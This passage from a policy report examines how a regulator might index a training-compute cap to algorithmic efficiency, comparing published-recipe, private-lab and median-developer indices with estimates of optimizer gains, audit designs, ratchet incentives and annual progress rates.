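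AdamW adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and works on the whole update at once. Any update matrix M can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ

where Σ contains the strength of the update in each of several independent directions. Muon approximately replaces M with UVᵀ, which makes all the strengths equal. The intuition is that a few dominant directions would otherwise crowd out the rest.

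### How much Muon saves

Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, reported that Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the training FLOP, a 1.9-fold gain. Most of them work at Moonshot AI, which released its code and a model trained with the method. They also found that the original Muon lost much of its advantage in larger runs until they added weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large.

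Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many such gains came from weak baselines. In a widely used setup for a small model, they doubled AdamW's speed just by changing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately and compared them on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best optimizers, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion parameters.

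Other estimates of Muon's gain vary. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW, a gain of 1.1 to 1.2 times. *Muon* (2025), a paper on using the optimizer with mixture-of-experts models, found that it needed 48–52% of the FLOP that AdamW did and that the gain grew slightly with model size. But its experiments scaled Muon's updates so that it could reuse AdamW's settings, and Wen and colleagues found that shared settings can make comparisons unfair.

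Even careful retests can disagree. In a study by Semenov and others, Muon performed worse than two variants of AdamW. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to batch size, the amount of text processed before each update. Semenov's most thorough tests used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen's used at least 400,000.

The cap depends on which of these estimates the regulator accepts. Suppose the index stands at 4 and the ceiling is 10²⁶ FLOP. If the regulator accepts a 1.9-fold gain from Muon, the index rises to 7.6 and the cap falls from 2.5×10²⁵ to 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP. If it accepts a 1.1-fold gain, the cap falls only to 2.3×10²⁵ FLOP.

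How much Muon gains over AdamW at the scale of a cap is unknown. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a modest amount of data. Several laboratories have nevertheless chosen Muon for much larger models. They would have little reason to risk an expensive run on a worse optimizer, so their choice suggests that Muon still helps at that scale, but it doesn't show by how much.

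### Gains that change with scale

Muon's advantage shrank as Wen and colleagues tested larger models, but other gains grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. A cap based on small tests can therefore be too high or too low.

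In the notation introduced earlier, f(C) is the gain over a base method that uses C FLOP. A regulator with ceiling E needs the gain at that level, so the cap is

F = E / f(E)

But the cap exists to stop anyone from reaching E, so the regulator has to estimate f(E) from smaller runs.

The paper extrapolated its results to about 10²² FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023. At that level of compute, the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Most other improvements were small, and they overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a total of 21.7×, but the combination delivered only 7.9×. A regulator should therefore test a complete recipe instead of combining claims about its parts.

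The base method also affects how fast the index rises. The paper describes a series of mixture-of-experts models that use more compute each year but no new methods. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at larger scales, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays constant. An index with an LSTM base would therefore cut the cap by 39% a year, while one with a transformer base would leave it unchanged.

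The evidence for this dependence on scale is still limited. The experiments used transformers with at most 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers a huge range. Ho and colleagues had allowed for a similar effect in their historical data and found it negligible.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the newer finding but suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. If so, a cap could change the pattern, because laboratories that could no longer use more compute would look for methods that work well just below the limit. Past trends would then be a poor guide to how fast the index should rise.

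### Measuring a recipe by reproducing it

The index body would have to train models itself or pay someone independent to do it. Wen and colleagues provide a workable procedure. On small models, they changed one setting at a time until no change improved the result. They then identified the settings whose best values depended on scale and retuned only those on larger models. They fitted a formula to these results to predict the best settings at 1.2 billion parameters. A full search for AdamW showed that the predicted settings were almost as good as the best ones.

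They also recommend comparing only finished runs, because an optimizer that leads halfway through training may lose its lead later, as the learning rate falls.

Testing would take little compute compared with the runs the cap regulates. Suppose the body tests a recipe with 20 runs of 10²¹ FLOP, 20 of 10²² and two of 10²³. Together they would use 4.2×10²³ FLOP, less than 2% of one run at a cap of 2.5×10²⁵. A thousand A100 chips could do this in a little over two weeks at their full theoretical speed. *ScAn-Bench*, a benchmark for testing methods of scaling analysis without repeating large training runs, could help with even less compute. But the largest tests in this example are 250 times smaller than a run at the cap, so the index should include a range of uncertainty.

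The recipe has to include the data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han combined open training methods from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with open datasets from successive years between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data mattered more than better models, though their experiments were relatively small, according to the excerpt in OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may explain most of what researchers usually call algorithmic progress.

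DeepSeek-V3 is only partly a published recipe by this standard, because DeepSeek describes the architecture and training settings in detail but the data only in outline. The index body could combine DeepSeek's methods with the best open dataset, but the result might be less efficient than the original. If the index body instead gave DeepSeek's scores full credit, the cap would reflect a dataset that other developers don't have.

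### The case for a published reference

The main advantage of this index is that outsiders can check it. A developer who thinks the regulator has overestimated a method can repeat the experiment and publish the result. Wen and colleagues released their code, training records and best settings, and an index body could do the same. The regulator would not need access to trade secrets.

As the five-developer example showed, developers who fall behind can also catch up by copying the method. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes the Tucano 2 models for Portuguese, shows that this can take little work. The developers compared AdamW with a combination of AdamW and Muon on about 25 billion tokens, found that training was steadier with Muon, and adopted it for their full run.

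A method gets easier to adopt when toolmakers build it into standard software. NVIDIA has added Muon to its training library and reports very little loss of speed on two large open models. Those are the company's own figures, but any user of the library can check them.

### Adoption takes time and skill

Other methods are much harder to copy than an optimizer. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model needed software that spread the experts in each layer across 64 chips and managed the traffic between those chips. Even Meta, with its large engineering staff, preferred a simpler design.

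Muon also has drawbacks. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), it beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW did better on language models given equal training time, because Muon's basic version spent over half that time on the optimizer itself. Muon was also more sensitive to poor tuning. On the paper's measure of performance during training, a developer who could try only one random configuration would fall an average of 13.7% short of the best result with Muon and 7.5% with AdamW.

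Under the published-recipe index, the cap falls for everyone as soon as the regulator recognizes a better method. If a new method doubles the best published efficiency, a developer still using the old one can reach only half the ceiling until it can switch. This mostly affects large developers, since those training far below the cap have room to spare. Runs already under way would also need protection, because a cap that fell partway through could make a lawful run illegal.

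The index also misses any method its inventor keeps secret, so in the five-developer example the regulator would not detect the leader's overshoot.

### The incentive not to publish

The index could also encourage more secrecy. Suppose the publisher in the example, whose efficiency is 4, finds a way to double it to 8. If it keeps the discovery secret, the cap stays at 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP and it can reach twice the ceiling on effective compute. If it publishes, the index rises to 8, the cap falls to 1.25×10²⁵ FLOP, and it can reach only the ceiling.

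Developers already lose some of their lead when they publish. The index adds another disadvantage for those that train near the cap, whose methods the regulator most needs to know about. If they stop publishing, the index will rise more slowly and progress will appear to have slowed, while the gap between published and unpublished methods grows.

The incentive to stop publishing is weaker, and may reverse, for developers with few chips. A company limited to 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, the amount DeepSeek used for V3, would lose nothing if the cap fell to 1.25×10²⁵. Its larger rivals could adopt the method, but the lower cap would cancel any gain in capability for those already at the limit. Publishing would therefore help them less than it does today. University researchers would also have little reason to stop publishing, so the index would probably keep rising, but it would depend more on people who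 can't test their methods at large scale.

### Delays and rewards

A regulator could wait, perhaps for a year, before counting new methods. This would give developers time to adopt them and let a developer that published keep its advantage under the cap for longer. If rivals would have discovered or copied the method within that year anyway, the developer would lose little by publishing it.

The drawback is that every developer could use a newly published method before the cap is adjusted. If the best published efficiency triples each year, a one-year delay lets any developer using the latest published methods reach three times the ceiling, and a six-month delay lets it reach 1.7 times. Many developers could exceed the ceiling this way, whereas a secret method might let one laboratory do so.

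The regulator could offset the delay by lowering the ceiling in advance to allow for expected progress. If it expected training to become three times as efficient during a one-year delay, it would divide the ceiling by three. Developers would still have time to adopt each new method, and publishing a method would still not affect the cap until a year later. But a sudden breakthrough would exceed the allowance, and if progress were slower than expected, the cap would be stricter than intended.

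The regulator could also let only the publisher keep the old cap for a year. In the example, the publisher could still reach twice the ceiling, but the regulator would know who was exceeding it and by how much. That would be safer than a general delay, though it would reward the discoverer with the capability the law is supposed to prevent. A cash prize would avoid this problem, but it would have to be worth more to a leading laboratory than a secret twofold advantage. If no affordable prize were large enough, the regulator would have to require laboratories to disclose their methods, at least to the regulator.

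## A leading laboratory's private methods: what can be measured

An index based on published recipes misses any methods that laboratories keep secret, but outsiders can still check whether a firm's released models score better than their training compute would predict. Mertens and colleagues did this for 809 language models, most of which have publicly available weights.

### Separating developers from their compute

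They fitted the equation

log-odds of score = a + b × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

where C is a model's training compute and the score is its result on MMLU-Pro. The period term captures progress that all developers shared. The developer term captures what one firm's models have in common beyond that, and the remainder belongs to the individual model.

To convert a developer term into an efficiency, they calculated how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount:

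efficiency = 10^(developer term / b)

With b at 0.79, DeepSeek's term of 0.28 gives the 2.3-fold advantage over small developers mentioned earlier, and Microsoft's 1.41 gives about 60.

The same conversion gives efficiencies of about 10 times a small developer's for OpenAI, 9 times for Anthropic and 13 times for xAI, but none of these differences is statistically significant. OpenAI's rough 95% range runs from a fifth of a small developer's efficiency to about 550 times it. The method therefore gives very imprecise estimates for the laboratories whose secrets would matter most for a cap.

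The ranking also depends on which models the regression includes. Microsoft is estimated to be 5.8 times as efficient as OpenAI across the full sample, but among the 61 largest models from the main developers, OpenAI is estimated to be 3.3 times as efficient as Microsoft. The second comparison is more relevant because a cap applies to large runs, but it uses far fewer models.

### Guesses about compute

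Laboratories that keep their methods secret usually keep their training compute secret too. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues used compute estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they describe these estimates as very uncertain. An error in compute causes a proportional error in the efficiency estimate. If a model used a tenth of the compute that the regression assumes, its true efficiency is ten times the estimate.

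Their figure for GPT-4.5, the best model in the sample, is about 4×10²⁷ FLOP, which looks too high. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so even 100,000 of them running at full theoretical speed for 165 days would perform only 1.4×10²⁷ FLOP. Training with 8-bit numbers would double that maximum, but it would still be below 4×10²⁷ FLOP.

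The claim that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier depends partly on the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, to GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute a rise of 2.9 to greater compute, partly offset by GPT-4.5 being inefficient for an OpenAI model. If GPT-4.5's compute was a tenth of their estimate, greater compute would explain about 2.1, which is still most of the rise.

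DeepSeek-V3 is a harder case because the result depends on how its training compute is counted. It becomes the best model when the paper drops the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, and the paper puts its training compute at about 6×10²⁵ FLOP. That is roughly what the usual formula gives for all 671 billion parameters. Counting only the parameters active for each token gives 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, a little over a twentieth as much. On the paper's count, greater compute explains about 80% of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3. On the lower count, with the same value of b, it explains only about a quarter. DeepSeek would then have used about four times Llama 2's compute for a gain that, according to the regression, should have taken more than 200 times.

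So better methods may have contributed much more at the frontier than the headline figure suggests. These figures are only a rough check, because correcting the compute of every mixture-of-experts model would also change b.

### One laboratory, many efficiencies

Models from the same firm differ greatly in efficiency, so no single number describes a laboratory well. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between a firm's 90th- and 10th-percentile models, which widened to 186-fold on a difficult mathematics test. If the 41-fold spread is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, a model at the 90th percentile is about 6.4 times as efficient as the firm's median model. A regulator could pick either model as representative, and the resulting caps would differ by that factor.

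Some of this spread has little to do with training methods. The leaderboard that supplied most of the data listed 770 models built on 211 base models. Variants of one base model often have the same recorded compute but different scores, so they appear to differ in efficiency in the regression. Specialization also adds to the spread, since a model tuned for mathematics may look inefficient on a broad test.

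The relevant figure for a cap is the efficiency of the best recipe a laboratory could use in its next large run. That recipe may not appear in any released model. An average over past models would understate its efficiency, while the highest-scoring small model might overstate it if that model's advantage disappears at larger scale.

### What laboratories disclose

Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, 2025) that every frontier company regularly finds private efficiency gains, or "compute multipliers," that give the same result for less money. He put many at about 1.2×, some at about 2×, and a rare one at about 10×. He guessed that the total gain had reached about fourfold a year, up from the 1.68-fold that his team estimated in 2020. Eight gains of 1.2× in a year would be enough for a fourfold improvement if their effects multiplied.

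Amodei argued that DeepSeek-V3 was "on trend at best," which implies that leading American laboratories had private methods at least as efficient as DeepSeek's. He gave no ratio, and he was writing about a competitor while arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. His figures are informed guesses that nobody outside the companies can check.

According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), after nine months of work on architecture, optimization and data, the company could match its earlier model Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute. Meta trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law to the results, and compared the FLOP needed to reach a given level of performance. *Life After Llama* notes that Meta kept the architecture, parameter count and training methods secret.

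This is close to what an efficiency index would need, but the baseline is Meta's own previous model, Llama 4 Maverick. If that model was half as efficient as the best published recipe, a tenfold improvement would put Meta only five times ahead of that recipe. Meta also said its new recipe was significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison, but did not say by how much in the announcement's text. Those models probably don't include its closed rivals' models.

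### Faster code and fewer FLOP

Anthropic regularly gives its Claude models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make the code run as fast as possible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the average speedup rose from about 3× with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52× with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

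A 52-fold speedup doesn't imply a 52-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. A run can get faster without using fewer FLOP, as with DeepSeek's 8-bit training. This can also happen when chips spend less time waiting for data. Other speedups come from removing unnecessary computation, but the two kinds can't be told apart from running time alone.

Amodei counts both kinds of improvement in his compute multipliers, along with some gains from better hardware. Dividing a cap by his fourfold figure would therefore lower it too quickly. Faster code still matters indirectly, because it lets researchers run more experiments, and they may find better methods sooner.

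### GPT-5 and the problem of post-training

OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks but probably used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI put more effort into post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text. New techniques at this stage trained models to reason through a problem before answering.

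Epoch AI illustrates the effect with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. The new techniques could match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. If cost is proportional to FLOP, that is a ninefold gain in efficiency. With a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP and an index of 4, this gain would cut the cap from 2.5×10²⁵ to 2.7×10²⁴ FLOP.

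Whether that cut is right depends on the capability the law is meant to limit. Epoch AI calls the saving a rough estimate that varies by benchmark, and Amodei says this kind of training helps most with mathematics, programming contests and similar reasoning. It might barely raise scores on an index of general knowledge. Reasoning models also use more compute on each answer, which a training cap doesn't count. Mertens and colleagues left them out because of this extra compute, so their estimates are of little use for measuring the methods behind those models.

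Distillation causes another problem. Suppose a laboratory uses 9×10²⁵ FLOP to train a large model, then 10²⁵ to train a small one on its outputs. If a regulator counts only the second run, the small model's recipe looks ten times as efficient as it does with both runs included. The regulator would need to count compute the same way for the index and the cap, since otherwise a laboratory could include the large model's compute when reporting its efficiency and leave it out when complying with the cap.

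### The case for a private reference

No outside method gives a usable figure for the leading laboratory's secret advantage. That uncertainty is also the best argument for measuring the advantage from inside the laboratory. An index tied to anything less efficient than the leader's best method leaves an overshoot of unknown size, and a regulator can't choose a sensible safety margin without knowing how large it might be.

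An index based on the leader's true efficiency prevents overshoot only while the figure is current. If the leader's efficiency improves fourfold a year, the overshoot just before each update reaches 4× with annual updates and 1.4× with quarterly ones. The cap doesn't restrict the smaller experiments that produce these improvements, and companies already spend heavily on them. Final training runs account for a minority of research and development spending on compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

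A rare tenfold discovery by the leader would severely restrict every other developer. In the five-developer example, the leader's efficiency would jump from 6 to 60 and the cap would fall to 1.67×10²⁴ FLOP, half of what DeepSeek used for V3. The publisher, with an efficiency of 4, could reach less than 7% of the ceiling and would have no lawful way to obtain the method that caused the cut. A regulator might accept this if it believed that exceeding the ceiling would lead to catastrophe, but probably wouldn't if its aim were less urgent.

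### Confidential reports and audited runs

A laboratory can report how much compute a method saves without revealing how the method works. It could send the regulator an efficiency figure with supporting test results and keep its code on its own computers, where inspectors could examine it. The regulator would then hold less information worth stealing. Inspections would still carry some risk of leaks, because the most valuable ideas can be very short. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets* quotes Amodei on "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code."

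Audited reference runs would provide better evidence than a report alone. The laboratory would train a series of small models with its best recipe, on chips whose use an auditor could check. The auditor would test the models with questions the laboratory hadn't seen and compare them with models trained by a standard base method. Meta's announcement suggests that laboratories already do much of this work for their own planning. The auditor would mainly add a common baseline and independent supervision.

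Even if the laboratory submitted its best recipe, the auditor would still have to extrapolate from the reference runs to the size of the cap, as in tests of published recipes. It would be harder to make sure that the laboratory submits its best recipe, since a worse one would produce a higher cap. The auditor could compare the reference runs with the laboratory's latest large model. If that model performs much better than the auditor would expect from the small reference runs, the laboratory probably withheld something.

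That comparison requires accurate compute records. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 range from 3.6 million to 16.5 million chip-days, a 4.6-fold difference. An outsider working with such estimates could easily miss a secret twofold efficiency gain. An auditor with access to the chip logs would have a much better chance of detecting it, but only after the laboratory had used the method in a large run.

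### What a published cap reveals

Even if the regulator keeps every report confidential, it has to publish the cap. If everyone knows the ceiling and the highest efficiency sets the index, anyone can calculate the leader's efficiency by dividing the ceiling by the cap. Rivals would learn that a better method exists and how much compute it saves, which might help them see where further research would be worthwhile.

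Averaging hides little when only a few firms report. If the five developers' average efficiency is 3.2, their efficiencies add up to 16. A rival who knows that the other four have efficiencies of 4, 3, 2 and 1 can work out that the leader's is 6. Statistical agencies often withhold figures that would expose a single company, but the cap can't be withheld because developers have to know it to obey it.

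The regulator could instead publish the index in coarse steps. If it rounded 6 up to 8, for example, rivals would learn only that the best efficiency lay between 4 and 8. The cap would fall from 1.67×10²⁵ to 1.25×10²⁵ FLOP, leaving the leader at three quarters of the ceiling. Rounding down would avoid that loss but let the leader exceed the ceiling.

The loss of secrecy may be tolerable. Meta advertised its tenfold gain while withholding the methods behind it, so at least one company considered the ratio safe to disclose. A laboratory might object more if a change in the cap revealed its discovery months before it released a model.

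### The ratchet effect

Economists who study planning have long known that people may hold back good results if those results lead to harder targets. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyzes this as a trade-off between a reward now and a harder target later. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar) recounts that in Soviet planning, a factory that met or exceeded its target received a higher one for later years, which gave its manager less reason to make an effort.

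The problem is worse when the regulated firm knows more than the authority. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) starts from the observation that a firm usually knows its own productive possibilities better than a central planner does. AI laboratories have the same advantage and can exploit it with less sacrifice. A factory manager who wanted to look less productive generally had to produce less, but a laboratory can use a better method while reporting an old one.

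Suppose the leader doubles its efficiency from 6 to 12. The table gives effective compute as a multiple of the ceiling when both developers train at their caps. The common cap uses the highest reported efficiency.

| Type of cap | Leader's choice | Leader | Publisher | Leader relative to publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Reports the gain | 1.00 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Common | Hides the gain | 2.00 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
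| Separate | Reports the gain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Separate | Hides the gain | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |

Hiding the discovery doubles the leader's effective compute in both cases. But under a common cap, it doesn't improve the leader's position relative to the publisher, because an honest report would have tightened the limit for both. A laboratory that cares mainly about staying ahead of similar rivals would therefore lose little by reporting. Under separate caps, the leader would lose its advantage by reporting honestly, so it has a stronger incentive to hide the gain.

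A rival with too few chips to reach the common cap may lose nothing when the cap falls, so a leader that reported its efficiency honestly would lose some of its advantage over that rival. The rival could even benefit from exaggerating its own efficiency. Suppose it has enough chips for only 3×10²⁴ FLOP and claims an efficiency of 30. If the regulator believed the claim, the common cap would drop to 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, and a leader with an efficiency of 6 could reach only a fifth of the ceiling. An auditor can catch exaggeration fairly easily by asking for a demonstration, but it is much harder to prove that a laboratory isn't hiding more efficient methods.

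Laboratories could also delay using their discoveries. Five gains of 1.2× multiply to about 2.5×, so a laboratory that saved them all for one large run just before its next report could exceed the ceiling by that factor before the cap was adjusted. Commercial pressure discourages long delays. Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's choices on GPT-5 partly to the need to release a competitive model quickly.

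*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments on pay and output in which substantial ratchet effects almost disappeared when the researchers introduced competition in the labor market. This is presumably because a productive worker who faces harder targets can look for another employer. An AI laboratory can't choose another regulator without moving to another country, so the result gives little reason to expect competition to weaken the ratchet effect under a training cap.

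### Reducing the incentive to hide

A regulator could remove the incentive to hold back by committing in advance to a schedule that no laboratory's report can change. Laffont and Tirole (1988) note that parties with discretion can use information others reveal, and a fixed schedule would take that discretion away from the regulator. But the cap would no longer follow actual progress. If the schedule assumed threefold annual gains and the leader achieved fourfold gains, the overshoot would grow to 4.2× in five years. Laboratories would also have a reason to hold back again as the schedule's revision date approached.

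Setting each laboratory's limit from other firms' performance would also keep its own report from lowering that limit. But the leader is the one laboratory whose efficiency can't be inferred from the others' results. In the original example, the best efficiency among its rivals is 4, so the leader could still exceed the ceiling by 50%.

Penalties might work better if laboratories had to register a recipe's efficiency before every large run. The regulator could then compare the registered figure with the finished model, and the laboratory couldn't claim that it discovered the method later. To deter cheating, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed what the laboratory gains by hiding its method. If the chance is one in four, the penalty must be more than four times the gain. Rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers would raise the chance of detection, since many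 employees would know what a large run achieved.

The regulator can also limit the damage from a false report by using the best published recipe as a minimum for the index. If the leader in the original example claims an efficiency of 2, the index stays at 4 and the overshoot is 1.5×. Confidential audits would then only raise the index, so even if they failed completely, the cap would be no looser than one based on published methods alone. The minimum would still depend on developers continuing to publish, which the index may discourage.

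## Typical practice: how far most developers trail the leader

An index of typical practice doesn't depend on any one laboratory's honesty. The regulator divides the ceiling by the median developer's efficiency. But it first has to decide which developers to include, and that decision can change the cap by as much as a year of technical progress.

### Who counts toward the median

Suppose the regulator counts every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the five developers in the earlier example qualify, with efficiencies of 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The median is 3, so the cap is 3.33×10²⁵ FLOP. If the regulator lowers the threshold to 10²² FLOP, six small companies with an efficiency of 1 also qualify. The median falls to 1, so the cap triples to 10²⁶ FLOP and the leader can reach six times the ceiling. This happens even if none of the six small companies can afford a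 run anywhere near the cap.

A minimum size prevents this, but it has to fall with the cap. If the regulator fixed it at a tenth of the starting cap and methods improved threefold a year, the cap would drop below the minimum in just over two years and nobody would qualify. Setting the minimum as a fraction of the current cap would avoid this, although it would gradually admit smaller developers.

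Inactive developers cause the opposite error. If the two least efficient of the original five stop training and the regulator removes them, the median rises from 3 to 4 and the cap falls by a quarter, though no developer has become more efficient. If the regulator keeps them, their old figures hold the index down for years. Counting every developer that has finished a large run in the past two years would be a reasonable compromise.

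The median also depends on whether it is taken over developers, models or training runs. Suppose the leader and the publisher each release one model, the median developer two, the follower three and the last developer eight. The middle one of these fifteen models has an efficiency of 1, so a median of models would give the same loose cap as admitting the six small companies. A median of training runs could make the cap too tight, because a leading laboratory may run thousands of small experiments. A median of models also depends on what counts as one model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists several reasoning settings of GPT-5.2 as separate entries.

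The developer is therefore the most sensible unit, with companies under common ownership counted once. The regulator should represent each developer by the most efficient recipe it has used in a recent large run, and test all the recipes at the same scale, close to the cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme model in which a better method raises capability only for developers with enough compute to exploit it. If real methods behave even partly like this, small developers will look less efficient in their own runs than they would be at the cap, and a cap based on those runs will be too high.

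### How fast methods improve

The best-known estimate, about 3× a year, comes from Ho and colleagues. They compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They tried about 90 versions of their equation and chose one that did well at predicting results left out of the fit. Their halving time, rounded to eight months earlier in this report, is 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a gain of 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives nearly the same range, 2–6×.

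According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that assuming equal efficiency across laboratories could bias this estimate in either direction. By that argument, true growth might be up to nine times slower.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each model its own efficiency. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on a single scale of capability, C. It then relates capability to training compute, F:

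C = k × ln(F) + b

k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. If one model's b is higher than another's by Δb, its algorithms and data are exp(Δb / k) times as efficient. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so with k at 0.168, efficiency grew about 6× a year.

The weak point is k, which comes from only twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama. The first two generations imply gains of 5× and 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20×. A low k means extra compute improves models only slightly, so a larger share of the improvement is counted as coming from better methods. The paper's overall range is 1× to 50×.

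A regulator could use the same equation to find the median developer's b, but it would face the same uncertainty. If the leader's b exceeded the median's by 0.3, the leader would be 4.5 times as efficient using the k from Llama 2, or 12 times as efficient using the k from Llama 3.1.

The paper also tracks the models with the highest b at each date, whatever their capability. Their efficiency rose by about 9× a year, compared with 6× for the most capable models. The ranges for the two estimates overlap too much to show a real difference, and neither group represents typical practice.

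The closest estimate of the rate for typical practice is probably the progress shared across firms, which Mertens and colleagues separated from the advantages of particular firms. They found a 7.5-fold gain between October 2022 and March 2025, or about 2.3× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar figure, 3.2× a year, based on the falling price of using open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. But that figure is for running models, and a training cap applies to training them.

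Epoch AI's newsletter gives a higher best guess, about 10× a year, which includes post-training. Public data on post-training compute is too sparse to measure that part reliably. The newsletter also notes that 10× a year would imply a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems too large for the changes in their algorithms. Better data and methods that work best at large scale may explain some of that gain.

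### Catch-up progress

Some much higher estimates measure the fall in the compute needed to repeat a capability that some model has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls this catch-up progress. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any before them. Depending on how one averages the lines, the compute needed fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. After considering other evidence, the author settled on about 20× a year.

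Despite its name, catch-up progress can be fast even when ordinary developers aren't closing in on the leader. Suppose the leader reaches some capability with 10²⁵ FLOP and repeats it a year later with 5×10²³. Catch-up progress is 20×, even if the median developer hasn't improved at all.

The two measures can differ greatly within one set of models. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, shared progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold, while the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold. The larger figure includes the advantages of the best firms and of their most efficient models. It is equivalent to almost 40× a year, which is within MIRI's range.

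MIRI's method probably overstates progress in training recipes. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the scores, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with around a tenth of the compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for its capability, not because methods improved tenfold in that week.

Another comparison in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is more persuasive. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. That is an efficiency gain of about 40× a year. But the newer model was more expensive to run because it generated far more text while reasoning, which offset some of the saving from training.

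| Source | What improves | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared by all developers | 2.3× | |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Cost of running open models | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | The most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | The most efficient models | 9× | 3–40× |
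| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Repeating an existing capability | 20× | 2–200× |

Catch-up progress is more useful for deciding which computers to monitor. *The Closing Window* points out that falling compute requirements eventually allow people to train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. The most compute-efficient known way to reach a capability is therefore what matters for monitoring, regardless of who found it.

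### From a lag to an overshoot

If the median developer follows the leader at a constant distance in time, the overshoot is easy to calculate. Let g be the factor by which efficiency grows each year and L the lag in years. If the leader's efficiency at time t is A₀gᵗ, the median developer's is what the leader's was L years earlier, A₀gᵗ⁻ᴸ. The leader's overshoot under a cap indexed to the median is therefore

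A₀gᵗ / A₀gᵗ⁻ᴸ = gᴸ

| Lag in efficiency | 3× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 years | 9 | 36 | 100 |

In the five-developer example, the leader is twice as efficient as the median developer. If efficiency grows 3× a year, the median developer trails by about seven and a half months, and at 6× a year by less than five.

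A constant lag gives a constant overshoot only while the rate of progress stays the same. If the median developer remains one year behind and progress speeds up from 3× to 10× a year, the overshoot rises from 3× to 10× within a year. If a regulator had lowered the ceiling threefold to allow for the original lag, the ceiling would then be more than three times too high.

### How far open models trail

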